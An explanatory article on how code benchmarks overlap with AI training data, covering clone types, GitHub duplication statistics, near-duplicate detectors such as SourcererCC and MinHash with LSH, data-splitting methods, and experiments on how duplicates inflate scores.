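# Overlap between training and evaluation data in code benchmarks, and what deduplication can and cannot remove

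## Why benchmarks built from public code overlap with training data

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks used to measure how well an AI model writes, repairs or describes software. Many benchmarks draw on public code, especially from GitHub, the largest site for hosting and sharing code. Developers also train their models on public code, much of it from GitHub, so the benchmarks and training data overlap, meaning that they share identical or nearly identical examples. When an evaluation set overlaps with any data the tested model learned from, researchers call this contamination, or data leakage. A high score may then reflect memory of the answers more than skill.

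The usual remedy is deduplication. The researcher runs a detector, a program that finds near-duplicates (highly similar but not necessarily identical pieces of code), and removes the surplus copies. This works on data the researcher can read, but for many of the models people most want to compare, nobody outside the developer has seen the training data.

### What a test score is supposed to predict

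Machine learning researchers normally divide a dataset into three parts before training. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to make decisions during development, such as which saved version of the model to keep. They hold back the test set until the end and use it to calculate the published score. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, randomly split the data into 50% for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing.

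A code-completion tool's test score should predict how well the tool performs on new code, because programmers want suggestions for programs they are about to write. This prediction assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the code the tool will be used on, and copied files violate that assumption.

Whether duplicates harm an evaluation depends on how the tool will be used. Allamanis points out that programmers paste existing code instead of retyping it, so duplicates don't belong in a test of code completion. A tool that makes deliberately scrambled code readable again will often have to process copied libraries, so its test should include them.

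Copies also do different damage depending on where they sit. Repeats inside the test set count more than once in the average. If a share *d* of the test files are surplus copies, then

reported score = (1 − *d*) × (average over distinct files) + *d* × (average over surplus copies).

If a fifth of the files are surplus, and a model scores 50% on the distinct files and 90% on the surplus ones, the reported score is 58%. A cross-set duplicate, with one copy in the training set and one in the test set, is a more serious problem because the model can answer from memory, so the score creates what Allamanis calls "the illusion that the model generalizes".

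### Two stages of training, two kinds of overlap

Early neural models of code were each trained on one dataset for one task, and a researcher could inspect all of the training data. Most researchers have since moved to training in two stages, a change that *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces to CodeBERT, a model from 2020. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large collection of text and code, called the pre-training corpus, typically by predicting missing or upcoming words. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task. For example, CodeBERT was pre-trained on CodeSearchNet, which has about 6.4 million code snippets. A researcher can then fine-tune it for code search on Python-150, which has about 92,000 snippets.

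The researcher usually picks the fine-tuning set and can read every line of it, but the model's developer picks the pre-training corpus and may or may not publish it. The Stack, a six-terabyte collection of source code, is an open corpus that anyone can search. OpenAI described the training data of Codex, its early code model, but did not release it, so the corpus is closed to outsiders. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories in May 2020 and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering. Developers of commercial models generally do both the pre-training and the fine-tuning, and keep both datasets private.

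A training corpus can contain public code even if it leaves out GitHub. Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google (2021) trained the models in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, without deliberately adding source files. The corpus still contained 13.8 million documents that mixed code with text, from places such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites.

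This arrangement creates two kinds of overlap. The first is between the researcher's own training and test sets. Hernández López and colleagues call this intra-dataset duplication, and the researcher can find and remove it. The second, which they call inter-dataset duplication, is between the test set and the pre-training corpus. It did no harm while researchers used each dataset on its own. Now a researcher can remove every duplicate between the fine-tuning and test sets and still test the model on code from its pre-training corpus. Many evaluations prompt the finished model without fine-tuning it, and in those only the overlap with the developer's data matters.

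### What counts as a copy

Software engineers call copied code a clone, and they have no exact definition of the word. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) describes the usual practice: two fragments are clones if they are similar under some chosen definition of similarity. Researchers do agree on four types. *Modeling Functional Similarity in Source Code with Graph-Based Siamese Networks* (2020) illustrates them with a function that finds the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. The same idea in Python, for positive whole numbers, starts from this:

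```python
def gcd(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

A **type-1** clone differs only in spacing, layout and comments:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    # Euclid's method
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b

    return a
```

A **type-2** clone has the same structure, but with other names or literal values:

```python
def hcf(no1, no2):
    while no2:
        no1, no2 = no2, no1 % no2
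    return no1
```

In a **type-3** clone someone has added, removed or changed whole statements:

```python
def hcf(no1, no2):
    if no1 < no2:
        no1, no2 = no2, no1
    while no2:
        no1, no2 = no2, no1 % no2
    return no1
```

A **type-4** clone does the same job with different code. This one tries every candidate from the top down:

```python
def common(x, y):
    for d in range(min(x, y), 0, -1):
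        if x % d == 0 and y % d == 0:
            return d
```

*A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) treats clone types 1 and 2 as well defined and types 3 and 4 as fuzzy, since researchers disagree about how much shared syntax makes a type-3 clone and how much shared behaviour makes a type-4 one. Studies of duplication in training data mostly look for near-duplicates, which Hernández López and colleagues equate with type 3. A search for similar text is unlikely to match the last function above with the first.

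### How much of GitHub is copied

The standard measurement of code copying on GitHub is *DéjàVu* (2017), by Cristina Lopes, Petr Maj and colleagues. Máj's *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (2023) reprints it in full. They analysed about 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects in Java, C/C++, Python and JavaScript. They left out forks, which are copies of whole projects that GitHub creates and labels as such, so the figures cover only copying that GitHub does not label.

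The researchers counted clones of whole files at three levels. At the strictest level, two files matched if they were identical byte for byte. At the second, files matched if they contained the same words the same number of times, ignoring comments, white space and punctuation, which catches type-1 clones. At the third, a detector called SourcererCC found pairs with 80% of their words in common, which includes lightly edited files. The study did not cover type-4 clones.

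| Language | Files (millions) | Distinct files, exact match | Distinct, ignoring comments and layout | No match even at 80% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| C/C++ | 61.6 | 27% | 23% | 13% |
| Python | 31.6 | 29% | 27% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The paper's abstract says that 70% of the code on GitHub is cloned, and later authors repeat that number. But the paper counts only 85 million distinct files out of 428 million, or 20%, so the other 80% are surplus exact copies. *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, Lopes's slides for a later talk, gives 79% identical, 9% similar and 12% original. The abstract on the programme page of SPLASH (2017), the conference that hosted the paper, also gives 79%, for a smaller corpus of 258 million files. The paper does not explain its 70%, and about 80% is the better figure for exact copies.

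JavaScript raises that average considerably. Its package manager, npm, downloads the libraries a project needs into a folder that programmers are supposed to leave out of the shared repository. Only 6% of the JavaScript projects included the folder, but those folders held almost 70% of all the JavaScript files. In the other three languages combined, surplus copies make up about 58% of the files. The figure is 71% for Python, the language of most of the benchmarks described below. Trivial files account for little of this duplication. When Lopes and colleagues dropped every file under 50 words and symbols, the distinct share of Python files rose only from 29% to 31%, even though the most duplicated file was the empty one, with close to 2.2 million copies in Python alone.

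The kind of code people copy matters as much as how often they copy it. The researchers traced 320 of the most duplicated files by hand to a few well-known libraries and frameworks. In a sample of 20 near-duplicate Python pairs, 17 were start-up code that Django, a web framework, generates automatically. One heavily copied C++ project was a homework template that several dozen students had uploaded unchanged. None of this code is much like a short puzzle with a known solution, so we can't use the overall duplication rate to work out how many benchmark answers a corpus contains. But the rate does show that a random split of GitHub files will very probably put copies in both the training and test sets.

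Benchmark tasks are often single functions, and a study that compares whole files can miss a function that someone pasted into a different file. Hernández López and colleagues cite two studies of these smaller pieces of code. Golubev and Bryksin examined 23,000 open-source Java projects and found duplication more common among methods than among files. Yang and colleagues compared 290 million Python functions on GitHub with 1.9 million snippets from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and found code that had moved between the two.

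Choosing popular projects only partly reduces duplication. Among the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, exact copies still made up 9% of the files in Java, 28% in Python, 41% in C/C++ and 44% in JavaScript. Allamanis also checked ten research datasets whose creators had already tried to remove exact copies, and found that duplicates made up 4.7% to 68.7% of each. The highest share was in Concode, a Java dataset whose examples are single methods.

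### The benchmarks

The benchmarks common in this literature differ in how close their tasks are to code that was already public, and those in APPS are very close. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) describes 10,000 problems from open coding sites such as Codeforces and Kattis, half for training and half for testing, with 232,421 human-written solutions. Programmers who practise on those sites often post their solutions. Chen and colleagues noted more than ten public repositories of solutions to Codeforces problems alone.

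Chen and colleagues therefore wrote their own benchmark by hand. HumanEval consists of 164 Python tasks, each with the opening line of a function, a description in plain language and an average of 7.7 tests that the finished function must pass. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. To make the estimate less noisy, they drew 200 attempts per task and calculated pass@1 as the fraction of attempts that pass, averaged over tasks. They noted that writing the problems by hand did not guarantee that the problems were new. For example, finding the greatest common divisor is an old problem even if the task description is newly written.

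MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) holds 974 short Python tasks that Austin and colleagues collected from paid crowdworkers, who were allowed to consult the internet. The team set aside 10 tasks as prompt examples, 374 for fine-tuning, 90 for validation and 500 for testing. Because they had their own pre-training corpus, they could compare the solutions with it, and they found little overlap.

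Both teams then posted their tasks on GitHub. A task that was new in the summer of 2021 has been public since, so any later collection of GitHub data can include both it and its solution.

The other three benchmarks test code repair. QuixBugs contains 40 small classic algorithms in Python and Java, each with a bug on a single line. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a project's code and a real report of a problem, and must produce a change that makes the project's tests pass. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 of those tasks that software developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. The reference solution to each SWE-bench task, called the gold patch, is the change that the project's own programmers made, and it was in the project's public history before the benchmark existed.

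## How near-duplicate code is found and kept out of a split

To keep near-duplicates of training files out of a test set, a researcher first finds the groups of near-duplicates in the data, then splits the data so that each group falls entirely on one side. Finding them is the harder step, because the researcher has to decide how similar two files must be to count as near-duplicates, and comparing every pair of files in a large collection takes too long.

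### Comparing files by their names and values

Allamanis released a duplicate detector along with the study of code duplication. It is a simplified version of SourcererCC, the program that Lopes and colleagues ran on GitHub. Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (*SourcererCC*, 2015) designed the original to search very large collections on a standard workstation and to find copies that programmers had edited heavily. Allamanis only needed to match whole files, so the new version could leave out parts of the original.

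The detector splits each file into tokens, the smallest meaningful pieces of code, such as a name, a number or a bracket. It keeps the identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on) and the literals (values written directly into the code, such as 0.5 or a piece of text) and discards the rest. From these it builds two fingerprints of the file, a set that lists each distinct identifier or literal once and a multiset that also records how many times each occurs.

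It then compares files by their Jaccard similarity, the number of elements two sets share divided by the number of distinct elements in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. The usual version of the formula for multisets counts repeats, so a name that occurs three times in one file and twice in the other adds two to the numerator and three to the denominator.

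Two files are duplicates if the similarity of their sets is above 0.8 and that of their multisets is above 0.7. Allamanis chose these thresholds from SourcererCC's defaults and some trials on C# code, and found that the results didn't depend much on the exact values. The rule is fairly strict, since two files with 90 distinct names and values each must share more than 80 of them to pass the first threshold. The second threshold separates files that use the same names but in very different amounts, such as a short file and a much longer one. Neither fingerprint records token order.

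The detector skips files with fewer than 20 of these tokens. It also treats similarity as transitive, so if file A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, whether or not A matches C. This saves time but can group files that don't match. Suppose A has 20 distinct names, B replaces two of them, and C replaces two more. A and B share 18 of 22 names, a similarity of 0.82, and so do B and C. A and C share only 16 of 24, or 0.67, which is below the threshold. Allamanis found that the shortcut did not hurt accuracy in practice.

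The detector outputs clusters of files flagged as copies of one another. Allamanis inspected 100 random flagged pairs from a JavaScript dataset and 100 from Java-Large, a collection of about 1.9 million Java files, and all 200 were real duplicates. Finding no errors in a sample of that size makes an error rate above about 1.5% unlikely, so the detector's precision (the share of flagged pairs that are true duplicates) is very high on these datasets. But these were easy cases, because most duplicates had the same file name and many were different versions of one file.

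Allamanis did not measure recall, the share of true duplicates that the detector flags. Measuring it would require checking the pairs the detector did not flag, where true duplicates are rare and hard to find by sampling. High thresholds tend to raise precision but lower recall, so the detector probably undercounts duplicates.

### A match that the detector misses

One MBPP task asks for a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched The Stack for code that resembled the benchmark's solutions. Here is the benchmark's solution beside one of the matches, line by line:

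| MBPP solution | Match in The Stack |
|---|---|
| `def test_distinct(data):` | `def is_simple(graph):` |
| `if len(data) == len(set(data)):` | `if len(graph) == len(set(graph)):` |
| `return True` | `return 1.0` |
| `else:` | `else:` |
| `return False;` | `return 0.0` |

Both functions remove repeated elements and check whether the length has changed. This method is common, so perhaps nobody copied it, but a model trained on the second function has been exposed to a way of writing the first.

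If we count `True` and `False` as literals, the benchmark's function has six distinct elements: `test_distinct`, `data`, `len`, `set`, `True` and `False`. The match also has six: `is_simple`, `graph`, `len`, `set`, `1.0` and `0.0`. The two sets share two elements out of ten, so their similarity is 0.2. The multisets have nine tokens each and share three, because `len` occurs twice and `set` once in both. Their union has 9 + 9 − 3 = 15 tokens, so their similarity is 3/15, which is also 0.2. The pair is far below both thresholds, although Riddell and colleagues scored it 79 out of 100 with a text-based measure and 93 with a structure-based one.

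The detector would never compare these functions, because nine tokens is below the minimum of 20. It can also miss longer functions if someone has renamed all the identifiers. The type-2 clone of the greatest-common-divisor function shown earlier shares no identifiers with the original, so its similarity is 0.

Comparing whole files can easily miss an exact copy of a function in a large file. If a solution has 15 distinct names and someone pastes it into a file with 300, their similarity is at most 15/300, or 0.05. Riddell and colleagues gave this as their reason for not using whole-file deduplication. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, found that after file-level deduplication of 306 repositories, 4.5% of the code in the median repository still lay in passages of at least 128 bytes that also appeared in other files in the same repository.

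When examples are single functions, researchers can compare them directly. *Code2Doc* (2025), which presents a dataset of functions with their documentation, removes functions that are identical apart from comments and spacing, then looks for near-duplicates among the rest by comparing their sets of identifiers. Comparing single functions avoids the problem of large files, but this search can still miss copies whose identifiers have been renamed.

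### MinHash with LSH

The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of files. Leskovec (2025), in slides for a Stanford course on very large datasets, calculates that a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. At a million comparisons a second, comparing them all would take five days, and comparing ten million documents would take more than a year. The training data of StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, includes 12 million files in Python alone.

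Model developers therefore use a faster, approximate method, MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing (LSH). *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) lists StarCoder, StarCoder2, SantaCoder, CodeParrot and Qwen among the models whose developers used it to clean their training data.

The method usually starts by cutting each file into overlapping runs of a few tokens, called shingles. With runs of three, the line `x = y + 1` becomes `x = y`, `= y +` and `y + 1`. The file's fingerprint is the set of all its runs, so unlike a set of names it preserves some of the order. Longer runs make the comparison stricter, because changing one token alters every run that contains it. A file of 100 tokens has 96 runs of five. If all the runs are different, changing one token in the middle replaces five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.90. Three changes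 far apart lower the similarity to 0.73, and a fourth lowers it to 0.66, below the common threshold of 0.7. The two short functions above share only three runs of five tokens, a similarity of about 0.07.

MinHash then replaces each file's set of runs with a short list of numbers. A hash function turns every run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each file. Every distinct run in a pair of files is equally likely to have the smallest number across the pair. If the run with that number is in both files, the two minimums agree, and otherwise they differ. So the probability that the minimums agree is the files' Jaccard similarity, which is the share of their distinct runs that appear in both. The program repeats this with, say, 256 hash functions and estimates the similarity as the fraction of minimums that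 agree. For two files with a true similarity of 0.7, the typical error is about 0.03.

Comparing 256 numbers is quicker than comparing two whole files, but there are still too many pairs to compare. LSH narrows them down by dividing each file's list of numbers into *b* bands of *r* numbers each. If two files have all the same numbers in a band, the program puts them in the same bucket for that band. Two files that share at least one bucket become a candidate pair, and the program ignores all other pairs.

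The chance that a pair becomes a candidate depends on its similarity, *s*:

- One number agrees with probability s.
- All r numbers in a band agree with probability sʳ.
- At least one number in the band differs with probability 1 − sʳ.
- Every band contains a difference with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.
- At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

This probability follows an S-shaped curve as similarity increases, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. With 32 bands of 8 numbers, a pair with a similarity of 0.5 has a 12% chance of becoming a candidate, while a pair at 0.9 is almost certain to become one. The steep part lies near the *r*-th root of 1/*b*, which is 0.65 for these values.

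The choice of bands matters a great deal. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes the cleaning of multilingual text, uses 14 bands of 8. *UltraData-Code* (2026), which describes a very large code dataset, uses 17 bands of 15. The formula gives these chances that a pair becomes a candidate:

| Similarity | 32 bands of 8 | 14 bands of 8 | 17 bands of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 5% | under 0.1% |
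| 0.6 | 42% | 21% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 56% | 8% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 92% | 46% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |

A similarity threshold doesn't fully describe a detector. Many programs calculate the similarity of each candidate pair and reject those below the threshold, which removes false alarms but can't recover pairs that were never selected as candidates. With 32 bands of 8 hashes each and a threshold of 0.7, the program would miss 15% of pairs exactly at the threshold.

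### Detectors in use in 2025 and 2026

Developers have kept the method but changed its settings. According to Chopra, BigCode, the project that created The Stack and StarCoder, first compared sets of single tokens with a threshold of 0.85. For SantaCoder, it switched to runs of five tokens and a threshold of 0.7, which removed a further 16–20% of the files. It kept those settings for StarCoder and The Stack v2. The project's script is public, and Chopra used BigCode's code for a study, as did Zhou and colleagues.

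*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter rule for the tasks used in the later stages of training. It compares runs of seven characters instead of tokens and requires a similarity of 0.95.

| Detector | What it compares | Pieces | Rule for a match | What happens to matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode's script, as Chopra ran it | Files | Runs of 5 tokens | Similarity of 0.7 | The first file in each group stays |
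| *UltraData-Code* | Files with the same extension | Runs of 5 tokens | 1 to 3 shared bands, depending on the file type | Half of each group stays |
| Zhou and colleagues | Benchmark examples and training files | Runs of 2 tokens | Similarity of 0.7 | People check every pair |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | New training samples and earlier ones | Runs of 7 characters | Similarity of 0.95 | The new sample goes |

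Chopra's experiment shows how much the threshold can affect the amount of code left after deduplication. A project's history contains every saved version of every file, and in the median repository the history was 19 times as large as the current code. Removing exact copies hardly reduced this, because the versions all differed. BigCode's script reduced the total to 2.0 times the current code at a threshold of 0.7, 3.3 times at 0.85, and 4.4 times at 0.9.

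Precision varies as well. When Zhou and colleagues compared 83 benchmarks with StarCoder's training data, two people checked each pair the detector flagged. Only 1,950 of the 6,691 pairs (29%, though the paper elsewhere gives 28%) were real duplicates. All 84 flagged pairs were real for QuixBugs, but only 221 of 2,175 were for SWE-bench. Allamanis's perfect score came from a different detector that compared whole files within a dataset, so it is weak evidence about searches for benchmark examples in a training corpus. Reporting overlap from automatic matches alone could overstate it several times over. Recall is again unknown, because Zhou and colleagues labelled only the flagged pairs.

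All these detectors compare text, so they can miss the same kinds of overlap. *Beam Model Technical Report* calls its own deduplication "a practical but imperfect control" because paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can have a low Jaccard similarity.

### Dividing the data once the clusters are known

If a researcher divides the files at random, ignoring clusters, most clusters end up on both sides of the split. Suppose 60% of the files go into the training set and 40% into the test set. If a test file has one other copy, that copy has a 60% chance of being in the training set. With two other copies, the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and with four it is 97%. Allamanis calculated that with this kind of split, 24.1% of the test files in Java-Large would have a near-duplicate in the training set.

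The simplest fix is to keep one file from each cluster and delete the rest before splitting, as Allamanis did to create fully deduplicated data. To keep all the files, a researcher can instead assign each whole cluster to one side of the split. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) provides a function for this in a Python library of data-splitting methods. This keeps detected copies of training files out of the test set, but copies within the test set still count more than once in the average.

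Allamanis suggests giving copies less weight instead of deleting them. If a file belongs to a cluster of *c* copies, its result counts for 1/*c*, so each cluster has the same total weight as a file with no copies. Suppose a model scores 90% on each of three copies in a test set and 50% on each of the two other files. The plain average is 74%, but the weighted average is (90 + 50 + 50)/3 = 63%. Allamanis proposes the same weights for training, because small variations between copies may help a model become more robust. However, weighting doesn't fix duplication between the training and test sets. If one of the three copies had been in the training set, the model could still have memorized the answer, and the two left in the test set would together count as one full example.

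Researchers can also split by project, putting all the files from a repository on the same side. This requires no duplicate detector, and it keeps the many copies within a single project from ending up on both sides of the split. In Java-Large's published split, which follows project boundaries, cross-set duplicates fall from 24.1% of the test set to 8.9%. The rest remain because programmers also copy files between projects.

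In *Idioms*, Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2025) combined deduplication with splitting by project. They trained models to reconstruct readable source code from compiled programs, using C projects from GitHub. Because a modified copy of a training project could otherwise land in the test set, they treated each repository as one long document, grouped similar repositories with MinHash, and kept only the one in each group that yielded the most data. They then split by project, since a model could otherwise learn a project's naming habits and data structures from some of its files and use them on the others. They cite earlier work on predicting variable names, in which failing to split by project inflated results by 200–300%.

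But a split by project isn't always the right test. Programmers often use a tool on a project it was trained on, and familiarity with the project's conventions is then a real advantage. For this reason, Allamanis split by file in some experiments.

Sometimes the copies belong in the test, as with the tool for unscrambling code mentioned earlier. The developers of one such tool, JSNice, told Allamanis that users often submitted code bundled with common libraries, in whatever versions they had. JSNice therefore had to be trained and tested on all those versions. Keeping just one would have made the test less like the tool's actual use.

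### Adversarial splits

Removing copies still leaves a test set that resembles the training set in other ways. An adversarial split goes further by making the two as different as possible. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) tested such splits on seven language tasks in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*. They measured the difference between training and test data by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of movement needed to turn one collection of points into the other. Finding the split with the greatest distance takes too much computation, so they approximated it by picking a random example, using its nearest neighbours as the test set, and training on everything else. They did this five times for each task and averaged the scores.

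They then compared the scores with results on new data from similar sources. Scores from random splits were too high, and those from adversarial splits were usually closer to the results on new data. In one task, a model had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. It made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on a random split, 71% fewer on an adversarial split, and only 45% fewer on new data. In four of the seven tasks, even the adversarial split gave a higher score than the new data.

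An adversarial split deliberately changes the mix of examples to test how the model copes with unfamiliar kinds of data. Deduplication removes repeats but otherwise leaves the mix much as it was, so the score still estimates how the model will do on more data of the same kind. An adversarial split doesn't replace deduplication. Copies of a test example are among its nearest neighbours, so most will join it in the test set and count repeatedly in the average, while others may still fall on the training side of the boundary.

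A large difference between the training and test sets does not always make the test harder. Larson and Shah tried several adversarial splitting methods, and text classification accuracy fell by as much as 36 points. But one method split film-review sentences mostly by length, with an average of 7 words in training and 15 in the test set, and accuracy did not fall. Their library has 31 splitting methods, and they warn that with so many, a researcher can easily find one that makes a model look better or worse. They recommend always reporting results on the random split as well. Neither study tested models on code, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

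### When the test set is fixed in advance

A public benchmark's test examples are fixed, so a developer who wants to avoid contamination has to remove matching material from the training data. Ordinary deduplication doesn't do this, because it keeps at least one file from every cluster of near-duplicates, and that file may contain the benchmark's answer.

Chopra found that the lines a gold patch adds to a SWE-bench project usually stay in the file through many later edits. For the median task, at least 90% of the substantial lines that the gold patch added were still present in 18 later versions of the files it changed. Deleting exact copies of the corrected file would leave all 18 in place. Near-duplicate detection would merge most of them but might keep one that includes the answer. A developer who trains on project histories therefore also needs to search every version in the training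 data for benchmark answers.

A common way to find near-duplicates is to look for any long run of tokens that a training file shares with a benchmark solution. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a dataset of industrial source code, reports a search for shared runs of 13 tokens, using solutions from HumanEval and MBPP in several programming languages. The search led to the removal of 907 of 404,720 files (0.22%). A single task, whose solution uses a standard way of dividing up a list, accounted for 380 of them. The paper concludes that most of the matches were common idioms, not copied solutions, but it reports removing the files anyway because losing a few harmless files does less harm than leaving an answer in the training data. Even this filter would keep `is_simple`, because the longest run that function shares with the MBPP solution is six tokens.

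## Controlled experiments on how duplicates change scores

To measure how much overlap changes a score, researchers have to control what a model trains on and compare results with and without the duplicates. The earliest such experiments on code used small models trained on a single dataset. In newer ones, researchers add test examples to a pre-training corpus and track the score as training continues.

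### Copies within one dataset

The formula given earlier comes from Allamanis. It weights the average over distinct files by 1 − *d* and the average over surplus copies by *d*, which Allamanis calls the duplication factor. If a set of ten files contains four copies of one file and six files that occur once, it has seven distinct files and three surplus copies, so *d* is 0.3. The same formula applies to the training loss, the error that a model learns to reduce, so a model trained on data with duplicates gives extra weight to whatever programmers copy most.

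The formula doesn't capture cross-set duplicates, which can raise a score even if the test set contains no repeats and *d* is zero. In Allamanis's experiments, removing the repeats inside the test set barely changed the scores, so almost all of the inflation came from cross-set duplicates.

For the ten research datasets mentioned earlier, Allamanis also calculated the share of test files that would have a near-duplicate in the training set after a random 60/40 split:

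| Dataset | One example is | *d* | Test files with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-Small | a file | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Python-150k | a file | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Python docstrings v1 | a function | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| C#-19 | a file | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Java-Large | a file | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| Python Autocomplete | a function | 20.3% | 24.5% |
| JavaScript-150k | a file | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Java GitHub Corpus | a file | 24.8% | 29.6% |
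| Python docstrings v2 | a function | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| Concode (Java) | a function | 68.7% | 77.8% |

The last column is always higher than *d* because *d* excludes one file per cluster as the original. Any file in the cluster, including that one, can land in the test set while a copy of it is in the training set.

Allamanis then tested several models from before 2019, all tiny by today's standards. Allamanis trained each model with the duplicates left in and scored it on two versions of the test set, one with cross-set duplicates and one without. The simplest model was a neural network that predicts the next token of a JavaScript file from the few tokens before it. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall, and BLEU measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

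| Task and model | Measure | With cross-set duplicates | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, neural network | Accuracy, all tokens | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Next token, neural network | Accuracy, identifiers | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Code completion, PHOG | Accuracy, identifiers | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Code completion, PHOG | Accuracy, text strings | 43.9% | 25.6% |
| Naming variables, JSNice | Accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% |
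| Naming methods, code2vec | F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| Writing documentation, Seq2Seq | BLEU | 13.9 | 12.3 |

Duplicates inflate scores most on rare names. Brackets and keywords follow similar patterns in all code, so a model can learn to predict them from any file. A name that one programmer invented may occur in only a handful of files, and the model has little chance of predicting it unless one of those files was in the training set. The neural network predicted 17.7% of identifiers correctly overall, but only 8.6% in the files that were not duplicated. If duplicated files held 24.1% of the test tokens, it must have predicted roughly 46% of their identifiers correctly.

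The effect also depends on the model and the task. JavaScript-150k and Java-Large have almost the same duplication rate, but duplicates inflated PHOG's identifier accuracy by about a quarter on the first dataset and code2vec's F1 by about a seventh on the second.

Allamanis also made the neural network larger by lengthening the vectors that represent its tokens. The gap between the two scores grew, presumably because the network used the extra capacity to memorize copies. A larger model can therefore outscore a smaller one partly because it has memorized more of the test. Allamanis recommends including a naive baseline that only looks up the most similar training examples. If this baseline scores suspiciously well, the dataset probably has a duplication problem.

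More recent work suggests that this distortion is uncommon among public language models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes a measure of contamination calibrated on 74 versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each fine-tuned on one benchmark under known conditions. By this measure, contamination had raised most scores by similar amounts across 47 public models, so it rarely changed their ranking. But the calibration models were all the same size, so they don't show how the gain varies with size.

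One weakness of Allamanis's comparison is that the two test sets contain different files. Duplicated files include configuration files and standard start-up code, which may be easier to predict even for a model that was not trained on them. A cleaner experiment would test two models on the same examples, with only one model trained on them beforehand.

### Copies in the pre-training corpus

Hernández López and colleagues first used Allamanis's detector to compare CodeSearchNet, the pre-training dataset of CodeBERT and several similar models, with five fine-tuning datasets. The detector found near-duplicates in CodeSearchNet for 22.8% of the examples in CodeTrans, 15.0% in Python-150, 13.8% in TL-CodeSum and less than 5% in each of the other two.

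They then built two pre-training sets of about 129,000 snippets each, sharing 100,000 snippets from CodeSearchNet. One set also had the 29,000 snippets that overlapped with the fine-tuning datasets, and the other had 29,000 that did not. Both sets had the same mix of Java and Python, so a difference in results could not come from the amount of data or the choice of language.

After pre-training a model on each set, they fine-tuned both models on the same data in three ways. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, the adjustable numbers in a network. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and trains small additional matrices. Prefix tuning also leaves them alone and trains only some extra vectors that steer the model. The researchers repeated each fine-tuning ten times and scored both models only on test examples that overlapped with the first pre-training set. The table gives the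 average score of the model that had seen those examples, followed by that of the model that had not:

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java to C# (CodeTrans) | 87.6 / 87.4 | 83.2 / 82.3 | 70.0 / 58.8 |
| Summarizing code (Python-150) | 19.2 / 19.1 | 17.8 / 17.0 | 17.2 / 16.0 |
| Summarizing code (TL-CodeSum) | 18.8 / 17.6 | 14.6 / 13.9 | 14.1 / 13.2 |
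| Searching for code (Python-150) | 79.0 / 78.3 | 77.8 / 76.6 | 75.1 / 73.9 |

The scores are BLEU, except for code search, where a higher score means the right snippet ranked higher in the results. Only the differences for TL-CodeSum and code search were statistically significant under full fine-tuning, but all eight differences were significant with the two lighter methods.

Hernández López and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Full fine-tuning can overwrite what the model memorized in pre-training, while LoRA and prefix tuning leave it in place. The researchers found further support for this explanation when they froze some of the network's layers, keeping them unchanged during fine-tuning. The more layers they froze, the larger the advantage of having seen the test examples tended to be.

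Most of the gaps are small, and they apply only to the overlapping part of each test set. That part is 22.4% of the CodeTrans test set, so even the 11-point gap there would raise the overall score by about 2.5 points. The ten repetitions varied only the fine-tuning, so they don't show how much two pre-training runs might differ by chance.

The researchers had already removed duplicates between the training and test parts of each fine-tuning dataset, which left the overlap with CodeSearchNet untouched.

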